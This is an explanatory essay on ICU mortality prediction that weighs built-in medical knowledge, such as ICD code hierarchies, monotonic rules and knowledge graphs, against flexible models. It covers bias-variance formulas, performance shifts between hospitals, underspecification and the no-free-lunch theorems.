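# Built-in medical knowledge versus flexible models in clinical prediction across different hospitals

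## Clinical prediction, built-in knowledge and differences between hospitals

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns what a hospital has recorded about a patient into the probability of some later event. Intensive care units (ICUs) have long used them. One system, APACHE IV, estimates a patient's chance of dying using data from the first 24 hours, and administrators compare its predictions with actual deaths to benchmark hospitals (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). The running example here is the same task, estimating from a patient's first day in intensive care how likely they are to die before leaving the hospital.

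Designers of a clinical prediction model can build in existing medical knowledge, such as the fact that a hip fracture is a kind of injury, or leave the model free to find its own patterns in past records. This choice matters more because hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and treatments, so a pattern or assumption that holds in one hospital may fail in another.

### From a record to a risk

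Clinical prediction uses data from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of diagnoses, drugs, measurements and procedures. For a patient admitted with pneumonia, the record of the first day might contain hourly heart rates, two measurements of lactate (a blood acid that rises when tissues lack oxygen), an antibiotic order and a chest X-ray. A typical entry has a code for what was recorded, a time and often a value.

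Some of the patient record can't be used for prediction because it is added too late. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospital staff assign billing diagnoses after reviewing the signed notes of the stay, so a model that used those codes to predict death at hour 24 would be using information that wasn't yet available.

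The model outputs a number such as 0.12, meaning that about 12 of every 100 patients with that score are expected to die. A training program runs the model on past patients, compares each predicted risk with what happened, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. A common measure of error is log loss, which is −log(p) for a patient who died and −log(1−p) for one who survived, where p is the predicted risk of death. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a predicted risk of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Developers then test the model on patients they kept out of training.

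Model families differ in how much they assume about the shape of the answer. Logistic regression assumes the most:

log(p / (1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here each x is an input and each b is a weight learned in training. One extra unit of lactate adds the same amount to the left-hand side (the log-odds of death), regardless of the starting level or what else is wrong with the patient. Most older ICU severity scores combine a few hand-picked inputs this way, and *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) cites earlier work that found the assumption that inputs combine this way unrealistic.

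An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve, so that risk can rise at both low and high body temperature, but the effects still add up. Boosted trees sum many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A single tree can split on lactate and then on age, so the effect of one can depend on the other. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and can fit almost any shape given enough data. A transformer is a neural network for sequences of tokens (units of input, such as one coded laboratory result) that learns how much weight to give every other token when processing each one. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion*, wrote out first-day ICU data as descriptive sentences and fed them to BERT, a transformer already trained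 on ordinary text.

### Every model has an inductive bias

Suppose the highest lactate in the training data is 8, and a patient arrives with 15. Logistic regression continues its fitted trend and predicts a much higher risk than at 8. Boosted trees have no split beyond 8, so they predict the same risk as at 8. Both models may have fitted the past patients equally well, so we can't tell from the training data which prediction is right.

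Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some patterns over others before it has seen the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples, a definition that *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes. Every learning method has such a bias. By the "no free lunch" theorem, which *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises, any learning algorithm that generalises better on some problems does worse on others. Even attention, the core operation of a transformer, has a bias, since it treats its inputs as an unordered set unless designers add information about their order or timing.

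Most of these biases, such as smoothness, additivity and linearity, are generic and suit predictions of house prices as well as patient outcomes. A built-in prior, by contrast, is an inductive bias that designers take from medical knowledge, such as a tree of diseases, the symmetry of the body, an equation for how the kidneys clear a drug, or a rule that higher lactate never lowers the predicted risk.

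Simplicity and medical knowledge are different properties of a model. A model that treats risk as a straight-line function of body temperature is very simple, but it is medically wrong because hypothermia and high fever are both dangerous. A large neural network built around a hierarchy of thousands of disease codes is complicated and contains a lot of medical knowledge. We can therefore learn little about the value of built-in knowledge from whether logistic regression beats a neural network. The distinction is even less clear for severity scores, since clinical judgement went into choosing their inputs but their additive form is generic.

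Designers can also choose how strongly to impose a prior. A hard constraint makes it impossible for the model to represent certain patterns, such as risk falling as lactate rises, so no amount of data can overrule it. A soft constraint penalizes the model for breaking the rule, or uses the rule as a starting point, and enough contrary evidence will override it. *How to Shift Bias* calls these "exclusive" and "preferential" bias, and measures the strength of a preferential bias by the number of training examples needed to overcome it.

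Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how the soft version works with a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, trained to minimise

data error + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

The penalty grows with the power j, so training uses the higher powers only when they reduce the data error by more than they add to the penalty. If the points lie on a line, the fit is a line. In tests on three artificial problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or outperformed 15th-order and 2nd-order polynomials without it at every sample size. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

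That seems right for new cases from the same source, which is what the polynomial tests used. When a model is used at other hospitals, though, the evidence that overrides a soft constraint still comes from the training hospital. If that hospital is unusual, the model will give up a sound rule to fit a pattern specific to that hospital. The error formulas below show how much a prior reduces or increases error in each case.

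### Scoring a prediction

In an example with ten patients, two died. The model predicted risks of death of 0.60 and 0.20 for those two, 0.40 for one survivor, and 0.10 for each of the other seven.

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. There are 16 ways here to pair a patient who died with a survivor. The patient who died has the higher score in 15 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94.

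The AUPRC summarises precision (the share of flagged patients who die) across all levels of sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flags). For example, if the only two deaths rank first and third by predicted risk, precision is 1 at the first death and 2/3 at the second. Averaging these values, which is one standard way of computing the AUPRC, gives 0.83. In a large sample, ranking patients at random gives an AUPRC of about the death rate.

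Accuracy is a poor measure when deaths are rare. If 9% of patients die, a program that predicts survival for everyone is right 91% of the time, but its AUROC is only 0.5. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark for severe infection in the ICU, uses AUROC and AUPRC for this reason. But AUPRC depends on the death rate, because precision does. If a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, including 40 of the 50 who die, its precision is 40%. At a hospital with 150 deaths per 1,000, its precision would rise to 69% even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

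Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the frequency of the outcome. The ten risks above add up to 1.9 expected deaths, which agrees well with the two that occurred. Halving every risk would leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC and AUPRC, unchanged, but the total would fall to about one expected death, which would badly mislead a doctor who acts on the predicted risk itself.

### Public data and external validation

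Much of the research on this task relies on a few public databases. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) introduced MIMIC-III in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, both come from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current release of MIMIC-IV covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The eICU database holds 200,859 stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and Pollard and colleagues note that the Boston hospital is not among them.

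External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Training on data from Boston and testing on eICU meets this definition, but training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV does not, because the two databases come from the same hospital and share patients. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) removed the shared patients, which barely changed the AUROC (0.861 and 0.864), and still classed the result as a test across time within one institution. The eICU data alone also allow external validation if whole hospitals are kept out of training. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) does this to predict death from first-day data, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals.

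Models usually perform worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) predicted death in the ICU after the first 24 hours using MIMIC-IV (from Boston), eICU, a Swiss database and a Dutch one. When the training and test patients came from the same database, AUROC ranged from 0.842 (Swiss) to 0.861 (Boston). When the models were trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, AUROC fell to 0.791 for the Swiss patients and 0.833 for the Boston patients. Calibration also worsened, and the predicted risks were often too high.

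### How hospitals differ

A difference between hospitals that changes how well a model works goes by the name of site shift here. It has several sources.

The most obvious difference between hospitals is their patient mix. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' data, 72% of the Amsterdam admissions were surgical, while 65% of the Boston admissions were medical. ICU mortality after the first day ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam.

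Coding habits differ even where hospitals share a standard. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* describes six sites that each used a different set of codes for the same injectable antibiotic, vancomycin. Only the training site's set gave the model a signal strong enough to use. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) had to gather eight item codes for systolic blood pressure in MIMIC-III to match a single field in eICU.

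Hospitals also differ in what staff measure, when, and how they record it. Only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any drug infusions on record, so a blank may mean that a patient received no infusion or that nobody recorded it. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 (deep coma) to 15. In Wang and colleagues' tables, the lowest first-day score among patients who died averaged 12.8 in Boston and 8.5 in eICU. This gap more likely comes from how the databases handle patients whom staff could not assess than from a real difference in alertness. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) left the scale out partly because the databases handle these patients differently.

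Treatment policy can reverse the link between a condition and survival. In a well-known pneumonia dataset, patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care, not because asthma protected them. At a hospital without that practice, patients with asthma could survive less often than others.

Finally, the death rate depends on which deaths and which patients a study counts. Published rates for MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single Boston hospital, include 7.3% for death in the ICU after the first day, 11.6% for death in hospital across all ICU stays, 13.7% for death in hospital among patients who stayed at least 48 hours, and 38.6% for death within a year.

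The joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y factors into P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). P(x) describes how often different inputs occur, and P(y | x) is the risk of the outcome given the inputs, which the model estimates.

| Difference | Change in the inputs, P(x) | Change in the relation, P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Yes | Only if something unrecorded, such as frailty, differs too |
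| Coding habits | Yes | Yes, where the same code covers different things |
| Measurement | Yes | Yes, where a blank or a value means something else |
| Treatment policy | Where treatments are inputs | Yes |
| Outcome definition | No | Yes |

If hospitals differ only in the distribution of inputs, a model that has learned the correct relation between inputs and outcome for all patients stays correct at a new hospital. Developers can try to correct other models by giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tried this and found little benefit. This suggests that the relation between inputs and outcome differed between sites, though badly estimated weights would give the same result.

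Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that we should expect clinical models to fail at new sites. Some failures come from avoidable mistakes, such as overfitting or using information from after the time of prediction, but others are inherent. Hospitals record a disease's causes and effects in the body only indirectly, through observations, and local routine shapes which observations are made, when, and with what instrument. A flexible model uses patterns produced by both disease and routine, because nothing in its training separates the two. Removing every input that is unstable across sites would not help much, they argue, since nearly all inputs are.

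They propose splitting the model in two. Each hospital trains its own "process model", which estimates the state of the body from the local record, and a shared "disease model" predicts from that state. Their best example is a system for eye scans that made 5.5% errors on its own scanner and 46% on another type. After its developers retrained only the part that maps the layers of tissue, the error fell to 3%. This worked because the developers knew which hidden quantities to estimate and could label them. Nobody had built the full version for general health records when they made this proposal, and they concede that retraining a whole model locally can be practical and effective.

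Pike trained models on the first 48 hours of data from 7,762 Boston patients and tested them on 43,878 patients in 204 eICU hospitals. Adding the course of each measurement over time to its latest value raised AUROC in eICU from 0.790 to 0.819. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements helped on later Boston patients (0.870 to 0.876) but made no clear difference in eICU (0.819 to 0.818). The measured values therefore transferred better between hospitals than the patterns of when they were taken, which suggests that Lasko and colleagues overstate how unstable the recorded values are. However, when Pike trained on eICU instead, timing and frequency did help in Boston, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Variety among the training hospitals may be the reason, although the two databases differ in too many other ways for the study to prove it.

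## Why a prior saves data and when it adds error

Suppose hospital A has treated n intensive care patients with a rare diagnosis, and its developers want to predict the next such patient's risk of death. The diagnosis belongs to a broader category, its parent, which has a death rate of 15%. The parent is common enough for the hospital to know this rate almost exactly. The true risk for the rare diagnosis is 20%, but nobody at the hospital knows that.

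The developers could use the death rate among the n patients and ignore the parent, as a flexible model would. They could use the parent's 15% and ignore the n patients, which is a hard constraint. Or they could mix the two, as a soft constraint does:

estimate = w × (death rate among the n patients) + (1 − w) × (parent's risk)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1 gives the flexible estimate, and w = 0 gives the hard prior.

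### The error of each estimate

Part of the error comes from chance. One patient's outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival, has variance s². If the risk of death is 20%, s² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average of n outcomes has variance s²/n, and multiplying that average by w changes the variance to w²s²/n.

The rest of the error is bias. If d is the true difference between the code and its parent (0.05 here), the mix falls short of the true risk by (1 − w)d on average, however many patients there are. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

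error = w²s²/n + (1 − w)²d²

For the flexible estimate this is s²/n, which shrinks as patients accumulate. For the hard prior it is d², which no amount of data can reduce. The two are equal when

n = s²/d²

The hard prior is more accurate than the flexible estimate when there are fewer patients than this break-even number, and less accurate when there are more. For d = 0.05, the break-even is 0.16/0.0025 = 64 patients. For d = 0.02 it is 400, so a prior closer to the truth remains more accurate up to a much larger sample size. A later section covers break-even sizes measured on real data.

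To find the best weight, set the derivative of the error with respect to w to zero. This gives w·s²/n = (1 − w)d², and therefore

w = d²/(d² + s²/n)

The table shows the errors for d = 0.05, in squared percentage points (an error of 25 means a typical miss of 5 points).

| Patients with the code (n) | Flexible (w = 1) | Hard prior (w = 0) | Best weight | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 20 |
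| 64 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 256 | 6.3 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 25 | 0.94 | 1.5 |

With 64 patients, the best mix of prior and data has half the squared error of either alone. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since an even mix has less error than either alone for any number of patients from 22 to 191.

Developers don't know d for a given code. If they did, they could add it to the parent's risk. They can, however, estimate how far codes usually differ from their parents, and replacing d² with the average squared difference gives a weight that works well across many codes. Actuaries use the same formula, called Bühlmann credibility, to set insurance premiums, and Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains it. The software library scikit-learn has a similar method that mixes a category's own average with the overall average. A section below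 covers methods that learn the weight.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make much the same assumptions about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent codes inside a model. They treat a code's embedding as its true position plus noise with variance σ²/n, and its true position as its parent's plus an offset. They tested BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. It placed codes closer to their true parents than to unrelated codes 85.1% of the time at the broadest level of the hierarchy and 58.6% of the time at the finest, where most codes are rare. They prove that averaging a code's embedding with those of its ancestors reduces the noise. But the proof covers only the variance, and averaging also moves each code towards its parent, which adds the bias in the formula above.

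A badly wrong prior can do harm at any sample size. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks on artificial points whose labels repeated around a ring like petals. One network averaged its output over rotations that matched the petals, and another averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle. In theory, the matching symmetry should divide the data needed by the number of petals. The measured saving was roughly that large, but the more cautious of two error ranges included no saving. The network with the wrong symmetry needed more data than one with no constraint, and the gap grew with the number of petals. Adly has more confidence in this second result, though the study was small and exploratory.

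### The same estimate at a second hospital

Hospital B has the same parent risk, 15%, but there the rare code differs from its parent by dB instead of dA. Hospital A's estimate centres on 0.15 + w·dA, while the true risk at B is 0.15 + dB. If B uses the estimate unchanged,

error at B = w²s²/n + (w·dA − dB)²

With dA = 0.05, the errors at B in squared percentage points are as follows.

| True risk of the code at B | Hard prior | Flexible, n = 64 | Flexible, n = 1,024 | Mix that is best for A, n = 1,024 |
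|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (dB = dA) | 25 | 25 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 15% (dB = 0) | 0 | 50 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| 10% (dB = −dA) | 25 | 125 | 101.6 | 95.6 |

When dB = dA, the formula is the same as before, and the flexible estimate is more accurate once A has more than 64 patients with the code.

When dB = 0, the extra risk was specific to A, perhaps because A's coders used this code mainly for patients who arrived from elsewhere in a bad state. The parent's risk is then exactly right at B, and the flexible estimate's error at B cannot fall below 25, however large n grows. The mix that is best for A gets worse at B as A collects more data. Its error at B is w·dA², which rises from 5 at 16 patients to 12.5 at 64 and 23.5 at 1,024, because the mix puts more weight on a pattern that B doesn't share.

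When dB has the opposite sign, the flexible estimate is off by about 10 points even with unlimited data, twice the error of the hard prior. A difference in treatment policy could cause this reversal, as with the asthma patients described earlier.

A difference like dA can appear even when the knowledge behind the prior is correct. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where collisions obey an exact symmetry but the detectors and the software that reconstructs the collisions break it in the recorded data. Hospital records have the same problem, and each hospital measures and records data in its own way.

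Developers at A don't know dB for any particular code, but they can ask what would work on average. Suppose that over many codes the differences average zero and have variance τ² at every hospital, and that a code's differences at any two hospitals have correlation ρ. Averaging the error at B over codes then gives a best weight of

w = ρτ²/(τ² + s²/n)

As n grows, this weight approaches ρ rather than 1. If the choice is only between the two extremes, the flexible estimate is more accurate at B when ρ is above 0.5 and n is above (s²/τ²)/(2ρ − 1). With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.75, n must be above 128 patients, twice the number needed at A. With ρ at 0.5 or below, no number of patients at A is enough.

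Adding hospitals can reduce error that remains however many patients each hospital contributes. With unlimited patients from each of H hospitals, the flexible estimate, which is the average of their differences, has an expected squared error of τ²(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/H) at a new hospital, compared with τ² for the hard prior. The flexible estimate therefore has a lower expected error once H exceeds (1 − ρ)/ρ, which takes at least five hospitals if ρ = 0.2. This would fit Pike's finding that the timing of measurements helped at a new site only after training on many hospitals.

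Sample size therefore determines whether a prior or a flexible model is the better choice within one hospital. Across hospitals, the choice depends on how much of the pattern they share, which one hospital's records can't show. Similar patient embeddings across hospitals don't show that a prior improves predictions either. Song and colleagues found that their embeddings differed less between eICU hospitals than BioBERT's did, but pulling codes towards shared parents could produce that result whether or not predictions improved.

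### Models that are equal at home and different elsewhere

In the two-hospital example, A's data pointed clearly to a risk of 20%, but often the home data can't distinguish between the candidates. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere.

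A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D in days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 10% a day. But the standard equations predict that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. More early case counts won't show which pair is right, but a prior on D based on clinical knowledge of how long patients stay infectious will.

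D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural mismatch, where the most accurate model at the training site relies on a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. Their example of a mismatch is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained model would learn to use the ink, and a prior against using it would lower accuracy at the training site. With underspecification, two runs of the same program can learn different patterns, and a prior can favor one of them without lowering accuracy at the training site.

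"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 US veterans. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three types of network and five random starting points for each. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a form of AUPRC adjusted for how common the injury was. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, the scores fell and spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions to different extents, and mostly for different patients and times.

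In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test data, so the prior that excluded this input added no error there. However, the experiment altered existing records instead of using a new hospital, and time of day doesn't only reflect hospital routine, because kidney function varies over the day.

Linear models can be underspecified too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genes, choosing differently each time among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The scores did about equally well on British participants in a large UK study, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best score for British participants was little better than picking one at random for the others.

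Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, show that a medical prior can change a model's predictions without changing its accuracy on data from the same source as its training data. They surveyed five clinicians and built nine rules into boosted trees that predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. One rule was that a higher tumour stage never raises predicted survival. The rules improved AUROC when the model had 100 or 200 training patients, but made no difference to it from 300 up to 8,000. With 68,345 training patients, the models with and without rules both had an AUROC of 0.77, but predicted survival in the model without rules still rose and fell erratically with stage.

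After a few hundred patients, the rules no longer affected accuracy, but they still determined which of several equally accurate models the developers got. It is unknown whether that model was the better one for other hospitals, because the test patients came from the same national database as the training patients. A prior that is wrong at the new hospital can also lead to a worse choice of model.

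### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Advocates of built-in knowledge often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that each problem needs its own specialised method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with a person who predicts on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so averaged over all eight it is right half the time.

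The weak point is the average, which gives the eight sequences equal probability. That amounts to assuming that past bowls carry no information about the next one, which would make learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no justification for this assumption. They defend the weaker claim that any algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They add that many standard methods use both data and a model that the user chooses. One can then reasonably ask whether a method does as well as the chosen model allows, and learning theory can often show that it does.

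*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that the theorems should play no part in choosing models. The theorems average over all possible ways of labelling data, most of which are random. Real data are far more regular, and neural networks tend to favour regular patterns. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well, although their built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels made no sense for such data.

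A generic preference for simplicity can therefore be enough, and the theorems don't show whether a clinical model needs medical knowledge. Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its preferences match the patterns that occur. For a model that moves from hospital A to hospital B, those patterns include dB. Every value of dB is logically compatible with A's records, so the model needs some assumption that connects the two hospitals, such as "B is like A" or "the code is like its parent".

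### Whether large models have made the account obsolete

Textbooks used to teach that test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters, because variance eventually outweighs the drop in bias. Researchers then described double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and falls again once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data perfectly. This second fall can make bias and variance seem like an outdated way to think about models with billions of parameters.

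Mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias for any estimator, including a huge neural network. Double descent is consistent with this formula, but it shows that the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict the variance. Wilson reproduces double descent with a linear model, and explains that once many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, adding parameters makes it easier for training to find the simpler solutions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is not expected under usual practice, such as stopping training early.

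For a given prior and a given n, bias and variance do trade off, because raising w lowers the bias and increases the variance. Reducing both requires more data or a better prior. Wilson calls the bias–variance "trade-off" a misnomer because some models have low bias and low variance. He is right that designers don't have to pick an extreme, as the mix at 64 patients showed.

Large networks can use the same kind of mix. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network that did well on small datasets with a large one that did well on big datasets. They gave the large network a weight c and penalised c², so training relied on the small network unless the data justified giving the large one more weight. The combination did well on both small and large datasets.

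They also calculate that if developers used 20,000 validation cases to choose among 100 million models, validation error and test error would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability. Developers can therefore safely use validation data to choose the model, or the weight w, for the hospital that supplied the data. The calculation assumes that the validation and test cases come from the same source, so this limit on the difference isn't guaranteed at hospital B.

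Soft constraints aren't always as good as hard ones, even within one source. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on up to 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and forces. The relevant symmetry is exact (d = 0 in the terms used above), because if a molecule rotates, its forces rotate with it. Networks with this symmetry built in improved faster as data and computing power grew, so their advantage widened. Training an ordinary network with an added loss that encouraged the symmetry did not give the same benefit.

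This seems to conflict with earlier work that Wilson cites, in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as a hard constraint. But the earlier networks had the symmetric solution built in as a preferred route, while the added loss only scored an ordinary network on rotated copies of the molecules. How designers soften a constraint may therefore matter as much as whether they soften it.

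Enforcing a prior softly can also take less computation. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) proves that the number of evaluations needed to enforce a symmetry by averaging grows linearly with the number of transformations if the symmetry must be exact, but only logarithmically if it can be approximate.

Few medical priors are as exact as rotational symmetry is for molecules, so there is a strong case for relaxing them when a model is used at the hospital where it was trained. More data from that hospital doesn't extend the case to other hospitals. A model trained on ten million patients with the rare code at hospital A would estimate dA almost perfectly, but its squared error at hospital B would still be about (dA − dB)².

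## Disease code hierarchies and medical knowledge graphs

In the two-hospital example, mixing a rare diagnosis's own death rate with its parent's gave a better estimate than either alone. Neural networks can mix a code's embedding with its parent's in the same way. An embedding is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents a diagnosis code in the network. The numbers start out random and change during training. A code that only ten patients have gets few updates, so its embedding is mostly noise.

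A diagnosis code's parent usually comes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code hierarchy that most hospitals use for diagnoses. In ICD-10-CM, the US version of the tenth revision, S72.001A means a fracture at the top of the right thigh bone. It belongs to the category S72 (fractures of the thigh bone), within the block S70–S79 (injuries to the hip and thigh) and the chapter on injuries and poisoning. Another hierarchy, the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), sorts the same codes into a few hundred broader groups. A model that treats codes as unrelated symbols has to learn from patient data alone that S72.001A resembles S72.002A, the same fracture in the left leg.

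### How a rare code borrows from its relatives

In an early neural method, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, replaced each code's embedding with a weighted sum of its own vector and its ancestors' vectors:

gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼeⱼ

Here gᵢ is the final embedding of code i, and j runs over the code itself and all its ancestors. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. To set them, a small neural network compares the code's own vector with each vector in the sum and outputs a score fᵢⱼ, which the following formula turns into a weight:

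αᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢₖ)

The table shows a small example with invented numbers and vectors of length two. It compares the weights a code might get if it were rare with those it might get if it were common.

| Vector | Value | Score if rare | Weight if rare | Score if common | Weight if common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code's own | (0.9, −0.6) | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Parent | (0.2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.11 |
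| Grandparent | (0.1, 0.3) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.04 |

If the code is rare, its final embedding is (0.20, 0.27), close to its ancestors. If it is common, the result is (0.79, −0.44), close to its own vector.

The borrowing happens during training. When the model makes an error on a patient with a common sibling of the rare code, training adjusts the vectors of the sibling, parent and grandparent. The rare code's sum also includes the parent and grandparent vectors, so its embedding improves even though this patient didn't have the rare code. The constraint is soft because the code's own vector always has some weight, and training can move it anywhere if the data justify it.

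The scoring network isn't given code frequencies, but the weights came to depend on them. In a model that predicted heart failure, the embedding for a rare type of collapsed lung with only five siblings came mostly from its highest ancestor below the root. The embedding for a rare jaw disorder with 139 siblings drew more on its parent, which had a reliable vector because there were enough patients among the siblings. The embedding for ordinary high blood pressure, a very common code, came mostly from its own vector.

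Choi and colleagues also predicted which groups of diagnoses would appear at a patient's next visit, using 7,499 patients from MIMIC-III. They measured how often a diagnosis that did appear was among the model's top 20 predictions. For uncommon groups (the 20th to 40th percentile of frequency), a recurrent network without a hierarchy scored 7.3% and GRAM scored 10.2%. GRAM reached 17.9% when its vectors started from data on which codes and ancestors occur together. For the most common groups, the network without a hierarchy and this version of GRAM scored almost the same, 62.4% and 62.7%. As the error formula predicts, most of the benefit came where data were scarce.

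Replacing every code with its parent, a much cruder method that imposes a hard constraint, also did well. It gave 13.3% for the uncommon groups and 63.9% for the most common, slightly better than GRAM. The outcomes were themselves broad groups of codes, so the detail this method discarded may not have mattered much.

In the heart failure test, GRAM with 30% of the training data had an AUROC of 0.834, about the same as the plain recurrent network with all of it (0.831). The paper's results support a reduction of about two-thirds in training data, not the "order of magnitude less training data" claimed in its summary. All these tests used patients from the same source as the training data, so they can't show whether the borrowed information is right for another hospital.

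### Relations beyond the tree

A code hierarchy has only one relation, "is a kind of". Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications (E11.2) is in the ICD-10 chapter on hormones and metabolism, and chronic kidney disease (N18) is in the chapter on the urinary and genital organs. Their only common ancestor is the root, so GRAM can share almost no information between them. A knowledge graph can link them directly with a relation such as "complication of". PrimeKG, a widely used medical knowledge graph, combines relations from more than twenty biomedical resources.

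Models usually process such graphs by message passing. In each round, the model averages every concept's vector with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation to the result. If diabetes is linked to kidney disease, the first round adds information about diabetes to the vector for kidney disease, and the second passes it on to the vectors of kidney disease's other neighbours.

Unlike a parent link, these extra relations don't justify assuming that the linked concepts are similar. We can expect a hip fracture to have much in common with other injuries, but a complication can be far more dangerous than the disease that causes it. A model can allow for this by learning a separate transformation for each type of relation. *Import What You Need* (Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) instead merges all relations between two concepts into one edge with no type or direction,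 so the network can't distinguish "causes" from "is a kind of".

The relations can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues asked a large language model, GPT-4o, to list complications of each diagnosis and kept only the links supported by PrimeKG or CCS, a little over 80%. Two physicians checked 240 of the resulting entries and found every relation correct in 96.7% of those for common diagnoses. The figure was only 90.8% for diagnoses that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, even though these most needed the added knowledge. Even correct relations may add little. In *KAT-GNN* (2025), a graph of diagnoses gave an AUROC of 0.765 with medical edges and 0.759 with random edges.

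### The ICD-10 hierarchy in pretrained models

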